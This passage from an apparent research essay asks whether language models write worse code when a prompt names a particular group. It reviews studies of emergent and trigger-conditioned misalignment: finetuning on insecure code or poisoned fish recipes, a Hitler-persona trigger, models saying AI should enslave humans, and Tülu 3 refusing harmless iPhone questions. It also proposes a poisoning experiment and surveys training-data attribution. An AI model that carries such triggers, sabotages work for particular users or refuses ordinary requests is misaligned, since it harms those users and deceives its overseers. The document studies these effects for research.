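Fully trained assistants often fail to act on what they have learned about sources. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave them invented documents in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to 4chan and fan fiction, and instructed them to disregard untrustworthy sources. The documents had matching web addresses, except for some unattributed conspiratorial texts.

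In one task, only an untrustworthy document contained the answer, so the model should have declined to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated claims from 4chan in 37% of cases and claims from fan fiction in 71%. The other four models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o and o3, repeated the untrustworthy claim in at least 90% of cases for every type of source.

The models did better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. GPT-4o answered wrongly in 10% to 34% of cases, depending on the pair of sources, and the reasoning model o4-mini in 1% to 7%. Choosing at random would give a wrong answer in about 50% of cases. The models therefore made some use of source quality, but less than they could have, since all of them could identify the better source when asked separately. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

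Ahdritz and Kleiman argue that because pretraining data has no metadata, models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. Their test on real news articles is consistent with this. Reliable and unreliable articles were more alike in style than the invented documents were, and error rates rose from an average of 20% to 29% for GPT-4o and from 9% to 24% for Gemini. The real articles also differed from the invented documents in other ways, so style may not be the only reason for the increase.

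These failures are weaker evidence against the co-occurrence explanation than they seem, because rejecting a false claim is different from writing careless text in a careless context. A model that copies a false number from fan fiction is, if anything, following its context too closely. And if models judge text by superficial features, a group's name could be one of them. The main difficulty for the explanation is that a model may associate a source with poor quality without this affecting its answers, and the same could be true of a group.

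### From a label to a group's name

The strength of the association is probably not the main obstacle, since Berglund and colleagues found a clear effect with a mention ratio of 3. But in their data, every description from a source began with its name, and there were only two sources. A group's name differs from such a label in several ways:

- **Frequency.** The name may appear in very few documents of the relevant kind. MeCo's addresses appeared before every document for most of training.
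- **Position.** A model that predicts text from left to right can use a name only to predict what comes after it. A group's name in a file header can affect the prediction of the code below, but a name in a closing comment can't. Order also mattered to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who found no effect of the tag on direct questions unless the person's name came last in the definition.
- **Competing evidence.** A few lines of bad code reveal more about a programmer than a place name does. Once the model has seen them, the name adds little, so training gives it less reason to learn the name's association. A short prompt contains fewer such signs, which would leave more room for the name to matter if the model has learned the association.
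- **Other uses.** A website's address always identifies where a document came from. A group's name may refer to the author, the user, a news subject or an alphabet, and each of these may go with text of different quality.

The experiments with explicit labels make it plausible that models can learn such an association, but a group's name should have a much smaller effect than a label with the same mention ratio. None of these experiments measured how much smaller. Researchers could measure the difference by pretraining small models on ordinary code files with invented group names added and the code itself unchanged. They would vary the mention ratio from 1 to 9, the number of files containing each name, and whether the name appears in a header, in a comment halfway through, or at the end.

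They would then give each model the same coding tasks with each name in the prompt. Names with a ratio of 1 would be the controls, because they are just as unfamiliar outside the training data but carry no information about quality. They would also compare prompts that put the name in a short instruction, such as "for an organisation based in" the invented place, with prompts that put it in a file header like those in the training data. If the name lowered code quality only in the header, the model would have learned the association without applying it to the kind of prompt CrowdStrike used. Finetuning experiments that attach bad examples to one topic come closer to this design, but their bad examples are far more concentrated than those in a web corpus are likely to be.

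## Training experiments that tie bad examples to one topic

Finetuning a model, or training it further on a small, chosen set of examples, is a quick way to find out what it learns from bad work on one topic. Most such experiments come from research on *emergent misalignment*, the effect that CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of them use malicious examples, but the co-occurrence explanation requires only careless ones.

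### From insecure code to general malice

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, which Evans (2025), one of the researchers, describes in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o on simple requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to code. Many answers were normal, but in others the model said that AI should enslave humans, expressed admiration for the Nazis or gave dangerous advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

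Finetuning on secure code had no such effect. Neither did finetuning on insecure code in examples where the user asked for it and explained why. The code was insecure whether or not the user had asked for it, so the model seems to have learned something about the assistant's motives and not just about code.

Evans's explanation resembles the hidden-quality formula, with the assistant's character in place of the document's quality. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code than a well-meaning one, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

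The malicious character may come from pretraining. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) broke down GPT-4o's internal activations into features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from finetuned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining and that finetuning on bad examples amplifies the malicious ones.

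Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The misaligned answers then appeared only with the trigger. A group's name could act as a trigger too if the bad examples in a model's training data were limited to prompts that mention the group.

Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether finetuning data must also include good examples without the trigger for misalignment to depend on that trigger. He trained three open models only on bad medical advice, and every example included an instruction to answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models gave misaligned answers in 12.2% to 22.8% of cases with the instruction and 0% to 1% without it. However, they had already learned good behaviour in their original post-training, so they still had some contrast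 to the bad examples.

Rewording the instruction roughly halved one model's rate, from 21.8% to 10–11%. Therefore, if a model can associate bad work with the word "Tibet", using "Tibetan" in a prompt might also have some effect.

### Recipes that are poisonous only with fish

An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest published one to the co-occurrence explanation, because it used a topic as the trigger. The researchers had a language model write recipes for 3,000 dishes with fish or seafood and 3,000 without. Each fish recipe contained something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, while the other recipes were safe. They then finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous fish recipes and the rest safe recipes without fish.

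They tested the models on eight open-ended questions, each in a plain version and a version about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. The table gives GPT-4o's misaligned answers to three of the questions after training with 20% poisonous recipes.

| Question, with the sea-themed addition in brackets | Plain | Sea-themed |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
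| Historical guests for a special (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |
| Feeling bored on a road trip (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the model's bad behaviour had spread from fish recipes to other conversations about the sea. On TruthfulQA, which doesn't mention the sea, the model did as well as the original GPT-4o, so a developer who ran only standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

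These rates are small. If each is based on about 100 answers, the dinner-party rate comes from one misaligned answer, and only the fishing-trip rate is clearly higher than chance would explain. The sea-themed questions had a higher average rate in both models at all three shares of poisonous recipes, which is stronger evidence.

The misaligned answers weren't entirely confined to the topic. Dubiński and colleagues report in their main text that the plain questions never produced any, but their appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some, even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

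The mixture with 20% poisonous recipes has the same share of poor documents as the invented example in the first section. But fish appeared in every poisonous recipe and no good one, so the mention ratio was infinite. In the invented example, the ratio was only 2.7 because the group's name also appeared in good documents. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the weaker associations that a web corpus is likely to contain.

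It also measured malice in open conversation, whereas the co-occurrence explanation is about the quality of ordinary work. A test closer to CrowdStrike's prompts would request a vegetable soup recipe for a fishermen's club, so that fish is irrelevant to the task, and check whether the recipe is worse than one for a chess club.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues also mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with helpful replies to ordinary chat requests. They asked the finetuned models the eight plain questions, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the average share of misaligned answers.

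| Training mixture and prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, code-like prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, code-like prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Up to 90% insecure code, no system prompt | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |

The share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data hardly mattered when the prompt looked like code. The hidden-quality formula helps explain why. Adding ordinary chat makes bad examples rarer overall, but nearly all the examples that look like code are still bad. By the same logic, good text about other subjects wouldn't protect a group whose documents are mostly poor.

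However, few groups are likely to be mentioned only in poor documents. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, so good and bad examples appeared in the same context. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. In the invented example, 40% of the documents that mention the group are poor, which might not be enough to make a model malicious. It could still be enough to make the model imitate them, because the formula's error rate rises steadily with the share of poor documents, without a threshold.

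Other cues related to code also raised the misalignment rate, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The note had a smaller effect than the code templates. This result is relevant to group cues because the note describes a person and the questions were unrelated to programming.

The researchers also found a hidden effect in the control where users ask for insecure code for a legitimate reason. GPT-4.1 finetuned on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials and resembled the training requests. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

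A cue may work even when the prompt negates it. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 to give answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The finetuned models almost always gave their name as Hitler under this prompt, and still did so in a substantial share of cases when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A model that associates a group's name with bad work might therefore do worse work when it sees the name, even in a favourable sentence.

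Further training on good examples removed most of the effect. After GPT-4o was finetuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, it gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the code-like prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt. But chat training may not remove misalignment in other kinds of work. Dubiński and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used safety training to eliminate misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

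### Uneven data without malice

A model can learn unwanted associations from harmless data too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1. Its post-training data is public. Developers assemble such data from many separate sets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and a model may also learn accidental patterns in these sets:

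- **A product name.** Several training examples refused to give technical details of the iPhone 13. Tülu 3 learned to refuse a whole range of harmless questions about the phone.
- **A language.** Tülu 3 gave much shorter answers in Malay than in English. Asked in English how many planets there are, it named all eight and explained what had happened to Pluto. In Malay, it gave only the number.
- **A format.** Data-extraction examples used headings such as "Context:" and asked for brief answers. When the researchers put 1,500 logic questions into this format, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

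The Malay result is close to a quality gap between groups of users because the answers differ in completeness. The iPhone result shows that a few examples containing a name can be enough to tie bad behavior to that name, at least for refusals.

Murray and colleagues also showed that the training data caused some of these patterns. Tülu 3's data contained over 100,000 examples of two-part mathematics problems, and 93% of their solutions included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Models trained on data without the phrase never used it. When the researchers varied the numbers of examples with and without the phrase, the models' use of it changed accordingly. The hidden-quality formula assumes this kind of imitation, although a stock phrase is much easier to copy than a level of skill.

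Later preference training and reinforcement learning with automatic checks strengthened some of the patterns and weakened others, but generally didn't eliminate them. The patterns also appeared in the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3. So if a group appears in post-training data mostly beside short or poor answers, a model could learn to give that group such answers even if the pretraining documents are good.

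Planted correlations don't always reduce accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on data in which irrelevant features, such as an unnecessary date, accompanied correct answers in 10% or 90% of examples. Accuracy often fell at 90%, especially when the preferred response was always "no answer", but in some mathematics tests it stayed the same or rose slightly. Supervised finetuning, which trains a model to copy good answers, worked better on questions about documents, while training on preferences between answers worked better in mathematics.

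The study shows that the result can depend on the task and the training method. It doesn't test whether a cue in the prompt lowers the quality of an answer, because the planted correlation involved the answers and not the prompts. It also has no finetuned model without the correlation to compare against, since all 162 models had at least 10% of it in their data.

Finetuning a model on good examples can lead to bad answers in a different context. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, finetuned four small open models on 1,000 questions and answers in which choosing by sex was appropriate, as in animal breeding. The models then gave misaligned answers to questions about gender equality among people 29% to 51% of the time, up from 1% to 3% before finetuning. The rate changed little for questions about unrelated subjects.

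Mixing in safety examples from the affected subject reliably reduced the effect, but general safety examples did not, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Similarly, if a group's documents teach a model a habit that suits one kind of text, ordinary post-training may not remove that habit from other kinds of text unless the post-training data covers the affected tasks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers designed the test questions to resemble the training questions, while a login form and a news article have much less in common.

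### Honest mistakes by people

Wang and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o on poor work that people had produced without apparent intent to harm. One set contained 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, and another contained about 5,000 low-quality answers to mathematics questions. For comparison, they used secure functions and good answers.

Some of the finetuned models gave misaligned answers, but these models were also incoherent. Among versions that were mostly coherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every human dataset. Training on careless work therefore seems much less likely to make a model malicious than training on deliberate sabotage.

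This result isn't evidence against the co-occurrence explanation, because the experiment measured malicious answers, not the quality of new code. Each dataset also contained only good examples or only bad ones, so nothing in the data linked poor work to a particular cue.

None of these experiments pairs a group's name with poor but innocent work. They also add the bad examples at the end of training, where a few thousand can have a large effect. The results may not carry over to pretraining, where a model sees such examples among trillions of other tokens and goes through post-training afterwards. In the pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about misbehaving AIs had only a small effect, which didn't last through post-training.

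### An experiment with four arms

A researcher could fill this gap by pretraining models on text about invented groups, whose names have no earlier associations. Each of the four explanations would need its own model, because deliberately spoiled examples can change a model's behaviour generally.

| Arm | What the model reads about the groups | What varies between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur code | Real code files, some good and some careless, with the group's name in a comment at the top | Mention ratio: ¼, 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
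| Hostile prose | Well-written articles about the group, without any code | Share of articles that are hostile: 0% to 100% |
| Spoiled help | Dialogues in which an assistant knowingly gives the group flawed code | Share of the group's dialogues that are spoiled: 0% to 100% |
| Few mentions | Code and prose of average quality | Number of documents: 0, 5, 50 or 500 |

The amateur-code arm follows the experiment proposed in the previous section, which adds invented names to existing code files. The total amounts of good and bad code stay the same, so only the association with the names can cause a gap. Each group would need several hundred files, since otherwise the arm would also test the effect of having too few examples. The hostile articles must be well written, or the model could learn carelessness from them. The spoiled dialogues belong in post-training, where a developer who followed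 a directive would most likely put them.

Each level should have several names, and the researcher should repeat the training with the names assigned differently, because a name that resembles a real place could distort the result.

All four models would then go through the same ordinary post-training, with dialogues that never mention the groups. Shuieh and colleagues' results are a reason to try both supervised and preference training. One version should also reward code that passes functional tests, and another should add a check for security flaws.

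The test would use generic, fully specified tasks, such as writing a login form for an organisation based in the invented place. The researcher should give each model these tasks before and after post-training, with the place's name both in a short instruction and in a comment at the top of a file. Some prompts should also be long, because Murray and colleagues found that added context weakened the patterns Tülu 3 had learned.

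The next table shows what the hidden-quality formula predicts for the amateur-code arm, using the invented error rates from the first section, where a fifth of all files are poor. The last column assumes that post-training cuts the odds of a flaw to one tenth.

| Mention ratio | Poor share of the group's files | Errors before post-training | Errors after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% | 12% | 1.4% |
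| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 67% | 37% | 5.5% |

An experiment would need about 90 independent responses per level before post-training, and about 520 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between ratios of 8 and 1. Comparing ratios of 2 and 1 would take about 900 responses before and 6,000 after. In a real experiment, the researcher would first grade the files, then calculate the predictions from the measured error rates.

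Pretraining a model that can write a secure login form is expensive. Adding the named files in the later part of an open model's pretraining would be cheaper. Tice and colleagues found that the timing of bad examples can change their effect, so pretraining smaller models with the files spread throughout would be a useful check.

A finetuning pilot would take even fewer resources. The researcher could repeat the fish experiment but replace the poison with ordinary kitchen mistakes, such as missing cooking times. Fish would appear in both good and bad recipes, at a mention ratio of about 3. If the model then wrote worse vegetable recipes for a fishermen's club, the full experiment would be worth running.

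### Results that would count against the co-occurrence explanation

The clearest evidence against the explanation would be an amateur-code arm in which errors don't rise with the mention ratio. The model would have to write sound code after a good example and worse code after a bad one, since the effect couldn't show up in a model that always writes poor code. The experiment would also need enough responses to rule out a gap even a quarter of the predicted size. A negative result from a small model would be weaker evidence, because imitation may grow with model size, as it did in Codex.

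If every invented name lowered quality equally, including those with ratios of ¼ and 1, the likely cause would be unfamiliarity or distraction. The bad-examples explanation also predicts better code for groups with a ratio of ¼ than for those with a ratio of 1. Scarcity could not easily explain this difference, because all the groups in this arm appear in the same number of files.

If the gap appears when the name is in a file comment but not when it is in an instruction, the explanation would barely apply to CrowdStrike's prompts.

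If a gap between groups appears before post-training and disappears afterwards, that would count against pretraining data as an explanation of how finished assistants behave. This evidence would be strongest if the gap disappeared even for security flaws that no rater or automatic test had checked.

If instead the hostile-prose arm shows a gap and the amateur-code arm doesn't, that would directly support the inferred-badness explanation, and poor code beside a group's name would no longer be a likely cause. If both arms show a gap, comparing the sizes of the two gaps won't settle which explanation applies to a real group, because that also depends on how much hostile prose and poor code the real corpus contains.

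## Tracing a quality gap to training documents, and the limits of doing so

Researchers who plant examples in the training data know what caused the bad behaviour, but with an ordinary model they have to work backwards from the gap to the documents behind it. Methods for *training-data attribution* try to do this by scoring how much each training document contributed to something the model does. Attribution is meant to show what the model learned and from which documents, whereas counts of documents that mention a group show what it could have learned from them.

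### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure a document's contribution is to remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. That takes one training run per document. An *influence function* estimates the result from the finished model. Let θ be the parameters of a model trained on N documents, L(z, θ) its loss on document z (how badly it predicts the text), and f(θ) any behaviour that varies smoothly with the parameters. Removing z then changes the behaviour by about

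change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

- **The document gradient, ∇L(z, θ),** has one number per parameter, which gives the change in the loss on the document if that parameter rose slightly. It shows which way the document pulled the parameters during training.
- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹,** turns this pull into a movement. The Hessian H describes how the average loss over the whole corpus curves around the final parameters. Where it curves steeply, the other documents hold the parameters in place, and losing one document hardly moves them. Where it is flat, they move further.
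- **The query gradient, ∇f(θ),** gives the change in the behaviour when the parameters move.

For example, a model might have one parameter and 1,000 training documents. If the gradient of one document is 2, the curvature is 4 and the query gradient is 3, removing that document shifts the parameter by 2 / (1,000 × 4) = 0.0005 and changes the behaviour by 3 × 0.0005 = 0.0015.

The estimate is accurate for small changes if the loss has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Language models generally meet neither condition.

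### Versions for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three ways around this:

- **Gradient similarity** leaves out the Hessian. A document scores high if its gradient points in the same direction as the query's.
- **TrackStar** compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together across documents and queries.
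- **K-FAC** treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, these hold 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects the strength of the curvature in each direction, at the cost of another pass over the data.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared methods on a model with under 2 million parameters and found that EK-FAC best balanced accuracy and computation. An older method, Arnoldi iteration, gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation per pair of documents.

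The document gradients also take a lot of computing resources, because each one is as large as the model. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can run attribution on models with 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. But each of its speed tests scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens, whereas Olmo 3's training mix has 5.93 trillion. Researchers therefore usually score a sample of the corpus.

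*Trajectory methods* follow the training run itself instead of relying on the final parameters. If the model saw document z at step s, and plain gradient descent continued to step T, leaving the document out of that step changes f by about

change in f ≈ η_s · ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ · [∏ (I − η_t H_t)] · ∇L(z, θ_s)

Here η_t is the learning rate (the size of the update) at step t, H_t is the curvature on that step's batch of documents, and I is the identity matrix, which stands for no change. The product in square brackets carries the disturbance through all the later steps. A method called MAGIC differentiates f back through every update the optimiser made, so it doesn't have to approximate the curvature.

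Text matching takes far less computation than any of these. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's models for passages that match an output word for word. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) distinguishes "corroborative" attribution, which finds text that supports an output, from "contributive" attribution, which concerns what shaped the model. Text matching is corroborative. Suppose a model writes a login form with an SQL injection flaw for a bank in Tibet. A search for the flawed line may find it in many tutorials that never mention Tibet. The model may well have learned the line from them, but that wouldn't explain why mentioning Tibet made the line more likely. That effect could come from documents that share no phrase with the output.

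### A query for the quality gap

An influence function needs a smooth behaviour f, and a count of flawed programs isn't smooth. The probabilities of fixed answers are. For each task i, a researcher can write two answers that differ only in the flaw, such as one login form that handles user input safely and one that pastes it into a database command. The model's preference for the good answer after a given prompt is

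s_i(prompt) = log p(good_i | prompt) − log p(poor_i | prompt)

The contrast then compares this preference with and without the group cue, summed over many tasks:

f(θ) = Σ_i [s_i(prompt with the cue) − s_i(prompt without it)]

If the cue makes the poor answers relatively more likely, f is negative. Each subtraction removes a set of irrelevant documents. If f used only the poor answer's probability, almost any document that teaches the programming language would score high. Subtracting the good answer's probability removes most of what the two answers have in common. A document that makes the flaw more common in everyone's code would still score high, so f also subtracts the preference measured without the cue.

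Attribution methods can handle such a query, since *Concept Influence* (2026) requires only that the behaviour be differentiable. Sindlinger and colleagues used a simpler contrast, the influence on a correct sentence minus the influence on an incorrect one. For two of the four grammatical patterns they studied, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone did not find the relevant training sentences.

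The explanations predict different scores. If the model imitates the code that appeared near the group's name in training, poor code with the name should have lowered f and good code with the name should have raised it. Code without the name should have had little effect, because it changes the answers to both prompts. If the model has inferred that the group is bad, hostile articles should have lowered f even though they contain no code. Attribution is less useful for testing the scarcity explanation, since no method can score documents that aren't in the corpus.

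The formula is linear in the query gradient, so a researcher can add up the gradients of a thousand tasks and then score each document once. It makes sense to check first that f agrees with the gap in the model's own answers, because a model may give the good answer of a pair a higher probability and still write something else. A base model is easier to study than an assistant, because an assistant's parameters have changed since pretraining.

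### Why a diffuse effect is hard to trace

Suppose f averages −0.08 per task, so the cue lowers the odds of the good answer against the poor one by about 8%. If a million documents cause this drop in equal parts, each contributes 8 × 10⁻⁸.

Suppose each score has an independent random error of about 10⁻⁶, more than ten times the true contribution. Over a million documents, these errors largely cancel. Their sum is about 10⁻⁶ × √1,000,000 = 0.001, so the total would still be very close to 0.08. But if every score also has the same error of 10⁻⁷, these shared errors add up to 0.1, more than the effect itself. Depending on their sign, the researcher would measure 0.18 or −0.02.

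A list of the highest-scoring documents would be useless here even without the shared error. The responsible million documents make up 0.1% of a corpus of a billion, so a random thousand would contain about one of them. If every score has random error of the same size, the top thousand would contain only one or two, and the rest would be there because of noise.

A shared error is quite likely because the query contains the group's name, and any document with that name may have a somewhat similar gradient, whether its code is good or bad. Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar with facts such as Paris being the capital of France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Another 22% (the categories overlap) were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They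 attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Because of that scaling, their scores can rank documents, but adding the scores up doesn't give the effect of removing those documents.

The researcher could remove any error caused by the name alone by comparing only files that mention the group, subtracting the average score of the good files from that of the poor ones. An error that also depends on code quality, perhaps because careless files are shorter, would remain. Running the same analysis for a group with a mention ratio of 1 would help detect it, since the effects of poor and good code that mention that group should cancel.

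### Influences that do not add up

Totals also depend on the assumption that the effect of removing many documents equals the sum of their separate effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this equality follows from the approximation and doesn't hold when a model is actually retrained. For example, if a corpus contains two copies of a file, removing one may have no effect even though removing both changes the model.

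The discrepancy could be large for a group cue. In the earlier invented case, a group appears in 2,000 relevant documents, 800 of them poor, and the model errs in 25.6% of cases with the cue and 18% without it. The table compares the sum of the influences with the true change in the group's error rate, both calculated from the hidden-quality formula.

| Documents removed | Sum of influences (points) | True change (points) |
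|---|---|---|
| The 800 poor ones | −9.3 | −15.0 |
| The 1,200 good ones | +8.9 | +20.8 |
| All 2,000 | −0.4 | −7.6 |

Removing every document that mentions the group would eliminate the gap, but influence scores predict almost no change. The model's estimate of quality depends on the proportion of poor documents, and removing a few good and poor ones together leaves that proportion unchanged. The estimate changes only when nearly all of them are gone, which an approximation based on tiny changes can't detect. A researcher who added up the scores of all documents about Tibet could therefore conclude that they had nothing to do with the gap when they had caused all of it. Separate totals for poor and good documents at least have the right sign.

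Heo and colleagues add a term to the standard sum for each pair of documents, which is positive when the two affect the target similarly. They tested this correction on six combinations of small models and datasets by removing groups of similar examples and retraining. The rank correlation between estimates and results rose in every case, by up to 0.67. In the harder cases, the standard sum alone was close to useless. The largest of these models was a small image classifier. In the invented case above, even a full second-order correction would only change the last estimate from −0.4 to −0.7 points.

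### How well the scores predict retraining

For simple models such as logistic regression, influence functions agree closely with retraining. For neural networks they often don't, and *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the disagreement into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving the equations inexactly, and for most networks these were at least ten times smaller than the other three. Those three arise because the estimate describes a different procedure from retraining, one that starts from the finished parameters instead of random ones, keeps the new parameters close to them, and does not account for the fact that training may have stopped early.

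Influence functions estimate fairly well how a finished model would change if it lost one document while its other predictions stayed much the same. Testing the co-occurrence explanation requires knowing whether the gap would have arisen at all without the documents. The two can differ because a small adjustment to a finished model could leave in place an association that would never have formed in a model trained from scratch without them.

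Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and another without any sentence they could find that had a certain property, then kept the test items that only the full model got right. For these items, they checked how many of each tracing method's ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property. With the best method, the share was up to 86% for phrases like "there are few", up to 51% for two other grammatical patterns, and 30% for reflexive pronouns, which an ordinary keyword search found perfectly. For facts, the share was at most 35%.

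Averages over all sentences were more reliable than the ten highest-scoring sentences. In most combinations of property, method and model, sentences with the property scored higher on average than those without it. This is encouraging for comparing groups of documents, although these properties were much more sharply defined than careless code.

Rare causes seem to be the hardest to find. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) finetuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then tested whether three influence methods could trace its harmful answers to those 20. The methods ranked a harmful example first in 92.5% to 95% of cases when half of the data was harmful, but in only 0.1% to 7.3% when 8% was harmful, which is no better than picking at random. Comparing the model's internal activations on the answer and on each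 training example succeeded about 98% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of influence functions to approximation errors, uncertain convergence and, more fundamentally, that a change in parameters needn't change behaviour. They tested a form of finetuning that takes little compute, and methods other than EK-FAC, so the result may not hold for pretraining. Harmful requests also resemble each other, which helps explain why comparing activations succeeded. For a quality gap, the same comparison would find documents similar to a login form for Tibet, whether or not those documents had any effect.

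Trajectory methods avoid some of these problems but do badly over long runs. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing versions assume plain gradient descent, but nearly all developers train language models with the AdamW optimiser. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with retraining results from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, and from 0.16 to 0.28 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With much smaller updates, the corrected method reached 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for Llama. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the document, and pretraining has many steps.

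In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. As a result, 45% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. Limiting the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of retraining was only about 0.2, too low to distinguish from chance with 12 retrained models per run. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation in a larger model was 0.86 to 0.99.

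Even accurate scores applied to only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same pieces of text was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of text did carry over. Types such as worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces. Retraining the same model might therefore have produced a quite different list of documents behind a gap, but a claim about a type of text, such as poor code that mentions Tibet, could still be true.

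Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven finetuned models. The methods used gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training data, but methods of different kinds agreed little. Finding out which methods are wrong requires cases with a known cause, such as the models with planted mention ratios proposed in the previous section.

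### Where attribution has worked

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced *induction heads*, a component of the model, instead of the model's answers. These heads help a model continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. They scored all the text that four small Pythia models saw while these heads were forming. Then they retrained the models with the same data order and random seeds but blocked learning from the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total. The heads formed later or more weakly. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner, and random samples had no comparable effect.

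This is strong evidence that attribution can find text with a causal effect. The conditions were favourable, though, because the heads form within a short part of training and the researchers could measure them precisely. Models trained without the high-scoring samples still ended up with heads of about the same strength, so the other text was enough to teach the pattern. An association between a name and poor work might be just as persistent if it came from many documents.

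Their approach suggests another query for the quality gap. If a model has an internal estimate of the writer's skill, like the one Karvonen found in chess models, a researcher could measure how the group's name changes that estimate and trace the change to training documents. The change would have to be clear, but it might be a less noisy signal than the probabilities of whole programs.

Matlin and colleagues describe a case closer to a diffuse fault in behaviour. Coalson and colleagues traced toxic output in a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text from the query and scored individual tokens instead of documents. Discouraging the model from predicting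 the highest-scoring 2% of tokens cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level. Careless code may be harder to trace this way than insults, which are particular words, because a missing security check leaves no token to score.

### Editing the corpus and training again

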